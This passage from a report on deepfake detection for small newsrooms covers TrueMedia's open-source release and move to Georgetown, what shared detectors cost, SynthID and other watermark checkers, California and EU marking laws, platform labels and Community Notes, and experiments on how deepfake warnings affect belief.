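On 27 January 2025 TrueMedia released its detection models, its website software and a program that checked posts on X. *Open source release* (TrueMedia.org, 2025) invited others to build on them and allowed commercial use, but a small organisation that downloaded everything would still not have had a working detector.

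The main gap in the release was the models' weights, the internal settings that training produces. Without them, a newsroom would have to train the models itself. A week after the release, TrueMedia had not given the weights to anyone because it was still deciding how to prevent misuse. According to the *TrueMedia.org ML Models Collection* (Kim, Karmakar and colleagues, 2025), researchers should apply by email with their affiliation and a project outline. The best in-house video model also has a separate licence, so the general permission for commercial use does not cover it.

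The website software, *deepfake-app* (Bayne, Schokking and colleagues), needs several other things before it will run:

- Detection services, with an access key for each one that requires it.
- Storage for pictures and a database for results.
- An account with the company that handles users' logins.
- Two supporting programs, one that finds the media in a social media post and one that schedules the analyses.

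TrueMedia's developers do not maintain the code they released and refuse requests for support. An organisation that got it running would have to retrain the models, repair the downloads and pay for the servers. Released code mostly helps another technical team start sooner, and TrueMedia did find such a team.

### TrueMedia at Georgetown

Georgetown University in Washington took over TrueMedia. In the McCourt School of Public Policy's *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown’s McCourt School*, the director of the school's technology policy centre argues that universities must act because federal law on deepfakes has stalled. Sejin Paik, TrueMedia's former product manager, moved with the project, so the new team includes someone who knows its earlier users.

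Sources differ on when Georgetown took over TrueMedia. GeekWire reported the takeover in 2025, after the January closure, and expected the service back online later that year. According to TrueMedia's own history, Georgetown stepped in during December 2025, "as the original nonprofit prepared to sunset". But the nonprofit had closed its service 11 months earlier, so the year may be a mistake for 2024.

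TrueMedia's public service did not return in 2025. In November 2026 TrueMedia was still inviting visitors to its home page to request access to a beta, or trial version. It has shown signs of activity, such as updating its *Privacy Policy* (2026) in June. TrueMedia's October 2026 description lists fact-checks of written claims and checks of images and audio, with video "to come", although the old site already handled video in 2024.

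The new service adds human review. According to TrueMedia's *How It Works*, results combine several detectors' scores with notes from the project's own forensics team, and a person checks every decision a model makes. This could catch some false alarms before they reach a newsroom, but it also means the service can only grow as fast as its team of faculty, programmers, students and volunteers. Camp.org, the original donor, still supports the project under its new host.

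### What one check costs

The average cost of a check, c, depends heavily on how many people use the service:

c = F / n + v

F is the fixed cost for a year, including salaries, retraining and testing; n is the number of checks; and v is the extra cost of running one more check.

TrueMedia's 2024 spending works out to about $45 a file for 60,000 files, including about $3 for information technology. This estimate is rough because it includes the cost of building the site, which would not have recurred in full in a second year, and leaves out the volunteers' unpaid work.

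The next table gives an invented example in which a group of newsrooms runs a shared detector with fixed costs of $300,000 a year, and each member checks ten files a month. Each additional check costs $0.40, roughly what Reality Defender charges per scan on its $399 plan. The last column adds $10 a file for a person to review the result.

| Members | Checks a year | Cost per check | Yearly cost per member | Cost per check with human review |
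|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6,000 | $50.40 | $6,048 | $60.40 |
| 100 | 12,000 | $25.40 | $3,048 | $35.40 |
| 300 | 36,000 | $8.73 | $1,048 | $18.73 |
| 1,000 | 120,000 | $2.90 | $348 | $12.90 |

With 50 members sharing the cost, each newsroom would pay less by buying its own plan at $399 a month, or $4,788 a year. Sharing becomes cheaper at 64 members. With 300, each member's fee would be about $1,000, or 5% of a $20,000 budget, which even a very small fact-checking group might be able to afford.

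Human review is a small part of the service's cost when few people use it, but most of the cost at 1,000 members, because software gets much cheaper per file as use grows while review time per file stays about the same. A large service could save money by having people review only uncertain or high-stakes results, but it might miss some errors that the software scores with high confidence.

### Five ways to pay

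Project grants have paid for much of the shared software in Europe. The InVID project ran from 2016 to 2018, WeVerify from 2019 to 2022 and vera.ai from 2022 to 2025. The EU paid for most of vera.ai, with additional money from Britain and Switzerland, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *And that's a wrap!* (2025). DW counts 23 tools and services that vera.ai's 14 partners built or improved. But vera.ai was a research project, and the partners never intended to turn everything into a finished product. Grants of this kind reward new results, but newsrooms also need someone to maintain existing tools.

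The browser extension outlasted each grant because AFP's Medialab took responsibility for it. AFP's own fact-checkers need such tools, so it has a reason to keep the extension working. However, some of the detectors run on former partners' servers, so AFP depends on those partners for them. DW expects most of the project's results to stay freely available for the foreseeable future, but that is not a commitment to retrain the detectors.

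A university can provide staff, students and computers for a detection service, which in turn gives its researchers real files to study. But the university may have only a limited duty to users. The University at Buffalo's DeepFake-o-meter, for example, accepts no responsibility for its detectors' mistakes. Maintenance may also suffer as students graduate and the university loses interest in work that no longer leads to publications.

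If a company donates access to its detector, it can update the model for newsrooms and paying customers together, so newsrooms don't have to retrain it themselves. But the company can later reduce that access, as Reality Defender did when it cut audio from its free plan. A written agreement that guarantees a minimum period of access and several months' notice of any changes would give newsrooms time to find a replacement.

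Membership fees would make a service accountable to its users. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, comes closest to this arrangement. It organised design workshops and training for its members during vera.ai, but did not use their fees to run the detectors. But if 150 of the 300 members in the invented example left, the fee for the rest would almost double to $2,048, and more might leave. The newsrooms that could not pay would probably have the fewest alternatives.

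Public funding could keep a service free for everyone, and anlen and Wojciak urge governments and leading companies to provide secure, long-term funding. But in the United States, the closure of USAID and cuts at the State Department have left a funding gap too large to fill realistically, according to Jackson (2025) in *The Past, Present, and Future of the US Information Integrity Field*. Government money can also make journalists uneasy about a tool that may be used to check recordings of government officials, so the funder should have no say over individual results.

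Most of the cost of a shared detector is fixed, so it needs a funder who will commit for several years, however many files are checked. Fees could then cover the smaller cost of each check. A grant is a good way to build a tool if the partners agree, before the grant ends, on who will maintain each part, including the servers.

### Update notices and retirement

Users often can't tell whether anyone still maintains a detector, because an outdated one keeps returning scores. anlen and Wojciak want developers to show a tool's current status and tell users about updates. Update notices would also help good tools recover from a poor start. Fact-checkers told them that they do not return to a tool they have dropped because it did not seem useful, so without notices they would miss any improvement.

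A useful update notice would give the date, the generators added to the training data, and the rates of false alarms and missed fakes before and after the update. Newsrooms could then decide whether to repeat their own tests. WITNESS gets this kind of information from the experts in its rapid response force, who explain how updates affect what their tools can do.

anlen and Wojciak, whose checklist asks developers to withdraw tools they no longer maintain, also want a retirement plan in place before a tool's release. They call for standards that set timelines for maintenance and criteria for withdrawal. TrueMedia handled its closure fairly well by this measure. It told users in advance, let them download their data and took the site offline, so nobody could mistake a 2024 detector for a current one.

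Removing an old detector also has drawbacks, because readers can no longer repeat past checks and the detector may still recognise fakes from old generators. A site could keep the detector available for these uses if it showed the date of the last update next to every score. But for a reporter checking a new file, removing the detector is safer than adding a warning that people may skip.

Developers have little reason to announce that their product has fallen behind. Schellmann and colleagues recommend shared clearinghouses that would test tools continuously and pass on the results. They consider shared verification underdeveloped and compare it to the wire services, which let newspapers pool the cost of reporting. A clearinghouse would need steady funding too, but by paying for one set of tests it could warn hundreds of newsrooms about a failing detector.

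### When everyone uses the same detector

The more newsrooms rely on one detector, the more of them will make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 20 newsrooms check the same 100 genuine photos, and every detector wrongly flags 5% of them as fake. If the newsrooms use different detectors with independent errors, at least one newsroom will doubt about 64 of the photos. But the chance that five or more newsrooms doubt a given photo is below 1%, so a newsroom with a false alarm will nearly always find that most others disagree.

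If all 20 newsrooms use the same detector on the same copies, they will agree about every photo and all be wrong about the same five. Each newsroom would also make five mistakes on average if they used separate detectors with independent errors, but with a shared detector, each mistake looks like a finding confirmed by 20 sources. Different real detectors fall between these two cases because their errors partly overlap. Someone who finds a way to fool the shared detector can also fool every newsroom that relies on it.

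This is an argument from probability, and nobody seems to have measured how often it happens in practice. It also has to be weighed against a small newsroom's alternative, which may be a worse detector or none. A shared service has one advantage here, since its developers can correct an error for everyone at once if users report it and the service has staff to respond.

Newsrooms can limit the danger of counting the same evidence more than once by naming the detector and its version when they publish a finding. An editor who sees that three other outlets used the same version will know to treat their results as one piece of evidence.

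## Detectors supplied by AI companies, and laws that require them

A company that makes an AI generator can hide a watermark in every file the generator produces and offer a program that looks for it. This lets the company recognise its own output without constantly retraining a detector. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced its watermark, SynthID, in August 2023. By May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

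### Matches and missing watermarks

SynthID adds a watermark by slightly changing the pixels of an image or video, or the frequencies in a recording. People can't notice these changes, but a matching detector can. The watermark can survive a screenshot, which discards metadata but copies the pixels.

A simplified example shows why a match is strong evidence. Suppose a generator hides the same sequence of 40 yes-or-no values in every picture. A genuine photo would match each value about half the time by chance. If the detector requires at least 36 matches, a genuine photo has about a 1-in-11-million chance of being flagged as AI-made. To recognise badly compressed copies too, in which some values have changed, the company can lower the requirement to 30 matches, but the chance of a false alarm then rises to about 1 in 900. SynthID's real design is more complicated, but any watermark detector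 involves a similar trade-off.

Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that DeepMind researchers tested a version of the image watermark designed for outside companies. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.72% of marked images after the most damaging alterations in the test, compared with 83.37% for the next-best method. These are Google's own figures, and they don't measure how well the public checker works.

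A missing watermark is much weaker evidence. The file may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or that hadn't yet adopted it when it made the file. Heavy editing or compression may also have destroyed the signal. In September, the EBU (2026) compared several companies' checkers and found that Google's missed an AI-generated picture after somebody photographed it on a screen. Internet users have also made tools that they say remove the watermark.

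In a hypothetical example, a fact-checking team receives 1,000 files. Half are fake, and 40% of the fakes come from generators that the checker covers. The checker finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine files. It returns about 180 matches, nearly all of them correct, but 320 of the 820 or so files without a match are also fake. A file without a match therefore still has a 39% chance of being fake, down from 50% before the check.

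If only 50 of the 1,000 files were fake, about 18 of 19 matches would still be correct, compared with 30% of the content detector's flags in the earlier Bayes' rule example.

### Two photographs of Mitch McConnell

Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky was hospitalized after an emergency call on 14 June 2026 and largely disappeared from public view. In early July, a picture that appeared to show him in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, spread on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in it, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The watermark had survived screenshots on several platforms.

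A few days later, McConnell's office released an authentic photograph to end the speculation. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that some forensic tools found no trace of AI in it and others gave a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could prove it was genuine. The absence of the watermark that had identified the fake couldn't prove it either. A C2PA record from the camera would have been better evidence, though readers would still have needed to know when and where the photo was taken.

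### When a watermark checker gives the wrong answer

The tool that checks for a watermark can be unreliable even if the watermark itself is good. For a long time, most people could check for SynthID, Google's watermark, only by asking Google's chatbot, Gemini. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) used Gemini to test a doctored picture that the White House had posted. Gemini first answered that the picture contained markers of Google's AI tools, but in the third test it answered that Google's AI had not made the picture.

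In July, Lead Stories found that when two files were uploaded to the same Gemini chat, the second got the same watermark result as the first (Schenk, 2026, *Warning*). Staff uploaded one real and one AI-generated file to each of four chats, varying the order and using both photos and videos, and the fault appeared every time. A fact-checker who uploaded a genuine photo and then a fake would have got a "no watermark" result for both. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this. Starting a new chat for each file remains a sensible precaution.

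False alarms may be more common in ordinary use than in DeepMind's test. In October Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector. Someone may have retouched the pictures with an AI tool despite the denials, and five cases don't give an error rate. But a newsroom that accused a politician of posting a fake based on one match could have been badly wrong.

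Google says in its guidance that its checker can, very rarely, detect a watermark in a file that never had one. It recommends collecting more than one piece of evidence before making a decision.

### Which company checks what

Google opened a separate website, the SynthID Detector, in 2025, but journalists and researchers had to join a waiting list. On 7 October 2026, Google announced that everyone could use the site (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Users need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons asked Google about other ways to log in and learned that there were none (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

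The table combines the EBU's comparison with Rijo's and Simons's accounts of the October opening.

| Checker | Whose output it recognises | Files | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector website | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | Images, video, audio | Anyone with one of three accounts; daily limits |
| Gemini | Google | Images, video, audio | Anyone; 100 MB a file |
| OpenAI's checker | OpenAI | Images, audio | Anyone; no video |
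| Meta's checker | Meta | Images, video, audio | Anyone; also accepts public links; 50 MB for video |
| TikTok's checker | TikTok and other ByteDance tools, such as CapCut | Images, video | Anyone; preview version; 20 MB for images, 100 MB for video |
| Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector | Many generators, without using watermarks | Video | Broadcasters and other organisations; public demo limited to 100 MB |

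The Nvidia product is an ordinary content detector, and the EBU had mixed results with the demo. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal. According to the EBU, a Reuters analysis in July found that Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

Before October, a reporter with a suspicious picture had to visit Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok separately. Google's website now covers both Google and OpenAI, which leaves three sites to check. A reporter can reasonably act on a match from any of them, provided they then look for other evidence. If each site had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, together they would wrongly flag at most about 0.3% of genuine files, compared with 26% for the six content detectors in the earlier example.

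The reporter with the mayor's voice message has fewer choices. TikTok's checker doesn't accept audio. OpenAI's does, but Google's website already covers OpenAI's output, so that leaves Google's website and Meta's. If neither finds a watermark, someone may still have cloned the voice with another company's software or an open-source program.

The website covers four companies, but not ElevenLabs, a leading maker of synthetic voices. This gap matters because most of the cases that WITNESS analysed were audio. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists both ElevenLabs and Apple among the companies working with Google on transparency tools. Google says the website will support Apple soon.

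Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a digital signature of the file for 24 hours, which could matter if the recording is confidential.

### Bulk checks and APIs

Google's terms forbid automated bulk checks on the new website, so a newsroom can check one suspicious picture by hand but can't send everything it publishes through the site. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* reports that Google offered no public SynthID API, partly because one could help attackers find ways around detection. Leibowicz and colleagues made the same argument for limiting how many files a user can submit.

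Google offers selected business customers an API that analyses noise patterns and other traces in JPEG, PNG or WebP images, according to InfoQ (2026). Google says it doesn't store the images. The API is also meant to recognise images from other companies' popular generators. Fact-checking is one of the advertised uses, but the first partners that Search Engine Journal names are Shutterstock, Snap, Avid, Fox Sports and Canva, none of which is a fact-checking organisation.

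### How fact-checkers use the results

AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the British organisation Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). Watermark checks have become part of that work. In September, a picture spread that appeared to show the British home secretary wearing a keffiyeh as a headscarf. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) cites a SynthID watermark showing that the picture was made with OpenAI's tools.

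Full Fact also combined a watermark with older methods to check a picture of a huge crowd, which social media users claimed showed the Unite the Kingdom march on 16 May 2026. Its article *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* reports that the picture had a Google watermark and had been online since at least February. The date, which readers could check for themselves, was enough to disprove both this claim and another that the picture showed a Shakira concert on 2 May.

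Schenk writes that fact-checkers and journalists often use SynthID tools. That fits the published examples, but nobody seems to have measured how many small organisations use them or how often the result changes a finding. Google counts a million verification requests a day, according to Rijo, but that total includes requests from everyone who asks Gemini about a picture.

### California's free detection tool

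California makes free checkers a legal duty. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) was due to take effect in January 2026, but lawmakers postponed it to 2 August. It covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than a million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in the state. Such a company must offer a detection tool with these features:

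- It is free and open to the public, though the company may set reasonable limits to protect its AI system against demonstrable security risks.
- It shows whether the company's own system made or altered an image, video or recording.
- It accepts an uploaded file or a link.
- It reports any data it finds about the system that made the file, but not personal data about the user.
- It has an API, so that people can use it without visiting the company's website.

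The company must also hide a mark in the images, video and audio that its system creates, and its tool must be able to detect that mark. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the mark must identify the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and include a unique identifier. The company can't keep an uploaded file for longer than it needs to comply with the law.

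The API could be the most useful of these requirements for small newsrooms. The developers of a browser extension could use it to send a file to every company's checker and show all the results on one page. Without a shared tool, the law could give reporters more websites to visit, because it only requires each company to recognise its own output. Google's SynthID website bans bulk checks by software, so it may not meet the API requirement. But the law allows some limits, and Google could meet the requirement with a different tool.

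From January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must also detect and display provenance data that meets a recognised standard. Where technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip this data from files. The definition of a platform includes messaging services that let someone send content to more than 100 people at once. These rules could preserve many of the C2PA records that platforms now remove.

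Also from January 2027, websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly provide generators that leave out the required marks. This rule doesn't stop people who already have a copy of such a generator from using it. Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders have until January 2028 to build marking into new devices.

Greater use of provenance data carries a risk for people who take photos and videos. WITNESS has warned that poorly implemented C2PA could enable surveillance, according to Schellmann and Kshirsagar. California's ban on revealing personal data addresses part of this concern, but the 2025 amendment exempts information in a digital signature, which it defines as identifying the person or organisation that vouches for the record. A photographer who digitally signs a picture under their own name may therefore have less protection than they expect.

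Industry associations, including the Consumer Technology Association, opposed the 2025 bill, while Consumer Reports supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That September, lawmakers delayed the original law, added exemptions, and removed several of the bill's requirements for platforms and device makers, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

The detection requirement may have changed since August 2026. TechInformed reports that Senate Bill 1000, which was awaiting an Assembly vote on 10 August, would replace the required tool with a revised "disclosure verification tool". It would also remove the million-user threshold and let companies rely on third-party tools, which could make a common checker easier to build. The bill needed a two-thirds majority and would take effect immediately if enacted. Anyone planning to use the API clause would first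 need to check whether the bill became law.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form as AI-generated or manipulated. The rule has no minimum number of users, so it covers smaller companies that California's law leaves out. But unlike California's law, it doesn't list the features of a free public checker, so a newsroom could receive a file that complies with the EU rule and have no convenient way to read the mark.

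An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It gave systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply with the marking requirement, while systems placed on the market on or after 2 August had to comply from that date, according to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026). The requirement now applies to both groups.

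These dates matter when a reporter interprets a missing mark. A picture made in November 2026 could have come from an older generator that did not yet have to mark its output. Companies also don't have to label material published before the rules applied, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

Google announced on 24 July 2026 that it was signing the voluntary code of practice that accompanies Article 50, and Massin presents SynthID and Google's work on C2PA as part of the same effort. Reporters will have fewer websites to visit if other companies choose marks that a common checker can read, but most of that work will remain if each company signs the code and keeps a separate watermark and website.

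The penalties differ greatly. California can fine a company $5,000 for each violation and counts each day a violation continues as a new one, so a single violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

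## From a finding to the public: does detection reach people?

On 3 December 2024, four days before Ghana's general election, a video was circulating in which a voice like Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia's called Ghanaians "very gullible and weak-minded", according to the American fact-checker PolitiFact. Bawumia was running for president. The Ghana Fact-checking Coalition compared what appears to be the same audio, from TikTok, with five of his past speeches and found unnatural changes of pitch and a more polished accent than his. Hiya's voice-clone detector rated the audio 80% likely to be a deepfake.

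Fact-Check Ghana's *Viral audio claiming Bawumia described Ghanaians as gullible AI-generated* (2024) gave the coalition's verdict on 5 December, two days before the vote. The fact-checking site Dubawa carried the same finding, and Adom Online, a general news site, reprinted it as *Did Bawumia call Ghanaians gullible*. PolitiFact covered the recording on 11 December, four days after the vote.

Tool use, published output and effect on the public are separate measures. Here, a single investigation ran a detector at least once and produced one finding, which appeared on three Ghanaian websites. The effect on the public is unknown because none of these outlets reported how many people who heard the voice also saw the correction, or what they believed afterwards.

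Tool use is easier to count than published findings or changes in what people believe. TrueMedia analysed 60,000 files, for example, but that figure doesn't show how many findings newsrooms published as a result, and a count of published findings wouldn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

### Local languages and closed groups

Small organisations can reach some people whom large ones miss. In the International Fact-Checking Network's latest survey, 60.6% of organisations published in more than one language at least occasionally in 2025, up from 52.5% a year earlier. Systems that rely on volunteers tend to neglect smaller languages. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites evidence from public comments that notes on X in languages other than English are far less likely to get ratings or appear publicly. (Meta funds the board to review its moderation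 decisions.)

People on messaging apps are harder to reach. In the same survey, 27.7% of organisations had started or significantly expanded a WhatsApp channel. A channel broadcasts to people who choose to follow it, so a correction only gets into a private group if a member passes it on. The local site with the mayor's voice message knows a listener with access to the neighbourhood group where the clip was going round, so the reporter can send that listener a short correction to post there. A tipline can likewise send a correction to everyone who submits a clip, and it can reach their groups if they pass it on.

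Short videos were among the most effective ways to reach new audiences for 72.3% of organisations, and long written reports for only 18.2%. But a 30-second video has little room for evidence, so many viewers will get the verdict without the reasons.

A bare verdict is also easy to copy. During Ghana's 2024 campaign, fake "news cards" with the logos of trusted media companies spread on social media, and newsrooms responded by stamping them "FAKE NEWS". Politicians and their supporters then put the same stamp on any card they disliked, true or not, according to Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025). The broadcaster GHOne started adding recordings of politicians' actual words to its cards so people could listen for themselves. Recordings are better than a stamp, but they can also be faked, and a link to the full speech would make them easier to check.

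Large organisations can spread a finding further when they work with specialists. Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* used an analysis from WITNESS's rapid response force to check a speech attributed to Ibrahim Traoré. One version of the video had 626,000 likes on Facebook. Human Rights Watch and the news site Rest of World have also reported the force's findings, according to anlen and Wojciak. These examples show that organisations share findings, but not how many people who liked the Traoré video saw the correction.

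### Fact-check labels, Community Notes and AI labels

A correction on a newsroom's website reaches only the readers who find it. Platforms can attach a correction to the post itself in three common ways.

| | Fact-check label | Community Note | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A professional fact-checker | Users who often disagree with each other | The platform or the person posting |
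| What it tells viewers | The claim is false or misleading | Extra context, often a correction | AI made or altered the item |
| What happens to copies | Software can label matching posts | Each copy needs its own note | The platform has to recognise each upload |

Meta's fact-checking programme used the first method in the United States until 2025, when Community Notes replaced it. Under the old programme, a "false" rating also reduced how many people saw a post, which a note doesn't do. Meta publishes a note only if enough contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. This rule is meant to keep out partisan notes, but it also delays publication, and a viral post usually gets most of its views in its first hours.

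*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares the output of Meta's fact-checking program and Community Notes. Meta put fact-check labels on about 49.3 million items in the EU during 2025. In the United States, its users produced just over 50,000 published notes in about a year and a half. Most of that gap probably comes from copies, since one fact-check can lead to thousands of labels, so the figures don't mean that European fact-checkers investigated a thousand times as many claims.

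Copies matter for deepfakes because people often download and repost them. On X, roughly 10% of proposed notes are published, according to Mündges. At that rate, if a fake circulated in 200 copies and users wrote a note for each one, about 180 copies would still appear without a note.

Meta says that it now adds notes to twice as many American posts a day as it labelled under its old fact-checking programme, but often not to the posts that fact-checkers have checked. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) examined posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its system is newer than X's and needs time. The comparison covers only claims that one fact-checker chose to check, but it shows that a professional finding now rarely reaches the Instagram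 post it is about.

The Oversight Board says Meta reportedly renewed its fact-checking contracts outside the United States for 2026 with less money. On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta wants notes to replace the fact-checking programme there but has given no timeline. During the test, users can sign up to write notes, but the public can't see them. Professional fact-checking continues for now.

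The Oversight Board objected that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. It had already advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries with a crisis or a long conflict, where a late correction can be dangerous. Mündges points out that Meta has not announced what result would persuade it to keep fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, the company will still remove misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes. A fake of a local mayor discussing a contract would probably not qualify for removal.

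Many small organisations never had access to these labels. In 2025, 56.2% of the fact-checkers surveyed took part in Meta's programme and 14.6% in TikTok's. A newsroom in neither programme has no way to attach its finding to the fake, however good the finding is. Fact-checkers who do take part may depend on the same company for their income. In *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026), the founder of the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center said that Meta's programme was its main source of revenue, so the centre could lose both income and reach if the programme ended.

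Platforms can label AI content automatically, without a newsroom's finding. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested how often Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube do this. They collected 10,722 posts, and experts examined 500 of them. Only 33% of the deepfakes the experts found on high-risk subjects had a platform label, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

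The researchers also uploaded material from ten popular AI tools that still carried standard provenance signals. Platforms labelled 61% of these uploads, although the signals should have made them easy to recognise. The platforms often removed the signals afterwards. Labelling seems to be improving. In an earlier test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, YouTube labelled about half of the uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. However, the two tests used different tools and platforms, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

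Even labelling every AI-generated item would not identify all misleading content. An AI label shows how an item was made, not whether its message is true, and a genuine video with a false description should have no AI label.

### The Ghanaian speech

Labels and detectors are mostly designed to expose fakes. They are less useful against the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-made.

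During Ghana's 2024 campaign, a video showed Matthew Opoku Prempeh, Bawumia's running mate, promising small-scale miners that the government would return their seized excavators. Illegal mining has badly damaged Ghana's forests and rivers, so the promise caused an immediate dispute. His spokesperson said that somebody had doctored the TikTok video and that the full 20-minute recording did not contain the quote, according to MyJoyOnline. (anlen and Wojciak write that the candidate himself called it a deepfake.)

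GHOne first asked two sign-language interpreters what the interpreter on stage had signed, but they gave different answers. Journalists then compared several videos from different angles, and the candidate's words were the same in all of them. The campaign still denied the quote, and newsrooms lacked the tools and expertise for a forensic analysis, so they turned to WITNESS.

Four expert teams found no evidence of AI manipulation, and neither did the detectors that two of them ran. But the teams relied mainly on the scene itself. A forger would have had to produce the same speech from several angles, with the candidate's lips, voice and hand movements synchronized, and the experts judged that no AI system could do this at the time.

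The conclusion is persuasive, but reaching it took far more work than exposing a fake often does. One clear fault can be enough to show manipulation, but showing that a whole video is genuine takes more than any single detail. Even if specialists find no fault, the video may still be a skilled forgery.

Detectors have the same problem. In the earlier base-rate example with equal numbers of real and fake files, 18% of the files that passed were fake. A politician's supporters can easily point to that remaining doubt.

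The experts' argument about what AI could do in 2024 also gets weaker as the technology improves. Wojciak and anlen describe video models released in 2025 that produce longer scenes with matching movement and speech. A newsroom with a similar video today should give more weight to where the recordings came from. If three people who don't know each other each hand over an original file and can explain where they were standing, the evidence doesn't depend on the limits of current software. The newsroom should also ask the campaign for the full recording it mentions.

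Agunwa and Cobbinah regard the campaign's silence after the findings as telling, but it doesn't show what voters believed. Neither writer is a neutral observer, since Agunwa works for WITNESS and Cobbinah works for the media group that owns GHOne.

### Do warnings change what people believe?

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested what happens when people know that a video is fake. In their first two experiments, Americans watched a secretly filmed video of a fictional local official admitting he had taken a bribe. Some saw a genuine recording of an actor, and others saw a version with another man's face swapped in. A control group saw the genuine recording with noise covering the confession.

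Before the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. Everyone then rated whether the official was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) through 0 (impossible to say) to +3 (definitely yes). The table shows the average ratings in the second experiment, which had 275 participants in seven groups.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
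|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Confession covered by noise | −0.29 | not tested | not tested |

The deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control group without the specific warning and by 0.91 points with it, so the warning removed about 63% of the effect. The remaining 0.91-point rise was unwarranted, because a video that people know to be fake is not evidence of a crime.

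Cohen's *d* divides the gap between two groups by the typical spread of individual answers. A value of 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. The warned and control groups differed by 0.60 here (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.05) and by 0.96 in the first experiment, which had 175 participants. Even people who believed the warning often continued to rely on the video.

A general warning about deepfakes lowered the guilt rating for the genuine confession video from 2.18 to 1.49 (*d* = 0.60). This is a concern for journalists because such warnings may help a guilty official as well as an innocent one. For the deepfake, the specific warning worked no better than the general one.

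In the third experiment, 223 people in Britain watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Falsely telling them that the genuine video was a deepfake lowered average belief in her confession from 2.00 to 1.56, but the difference could have been due to chance. The evidence that falsely calling a real video a deepfake makes people believe it less is therefore weaker than the evidence that deepfakes keep influencing people despite a warning.

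The people and stories were invented, and some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge. The warnings also came before the video, while a fact-check usually comes after it. However, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes two more experiments with a similar result. A specific warning made a video seem less reliable but only partly reduced its effect on judgements of guilt.

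Deepfakes can also do damage when people don't believe them. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of earlier research, cites a study in which a deepfake made people think worse of a politician even if they did not find it credible. Labels also have side effects. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of UK adults, AI labels made texts seem less accurate but had little effect on the other outcomes. The experiment tested written text, so its findings may not apply to video. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite research in which labels made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label.

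Much less is known about sharing. Clark and Lewandowsky did not measure it, but they cite research in which general media-literacy messages reduced people's intention to share deepfakes, at least among those less inclined to believe misleading claims. Schellmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that Community Notes can slow a post's spread and make its author more likely to delete it. This evidence concerns actual behaviour, but only for posts that get a note.

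The share of deepfakes that platforms label matters as much as the wording of the labels. Suppose every label removed 63% of a deepfake's influence, as the specific warning did in the second experiment. If labelled and unlabelled deepfakes had equal audiences, labelling 33% of them would remove about a fifth of their total influence. The real figure is probably lower, because a small "AI" tag is easier to miss than a full-screen warning.

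### What should come first?

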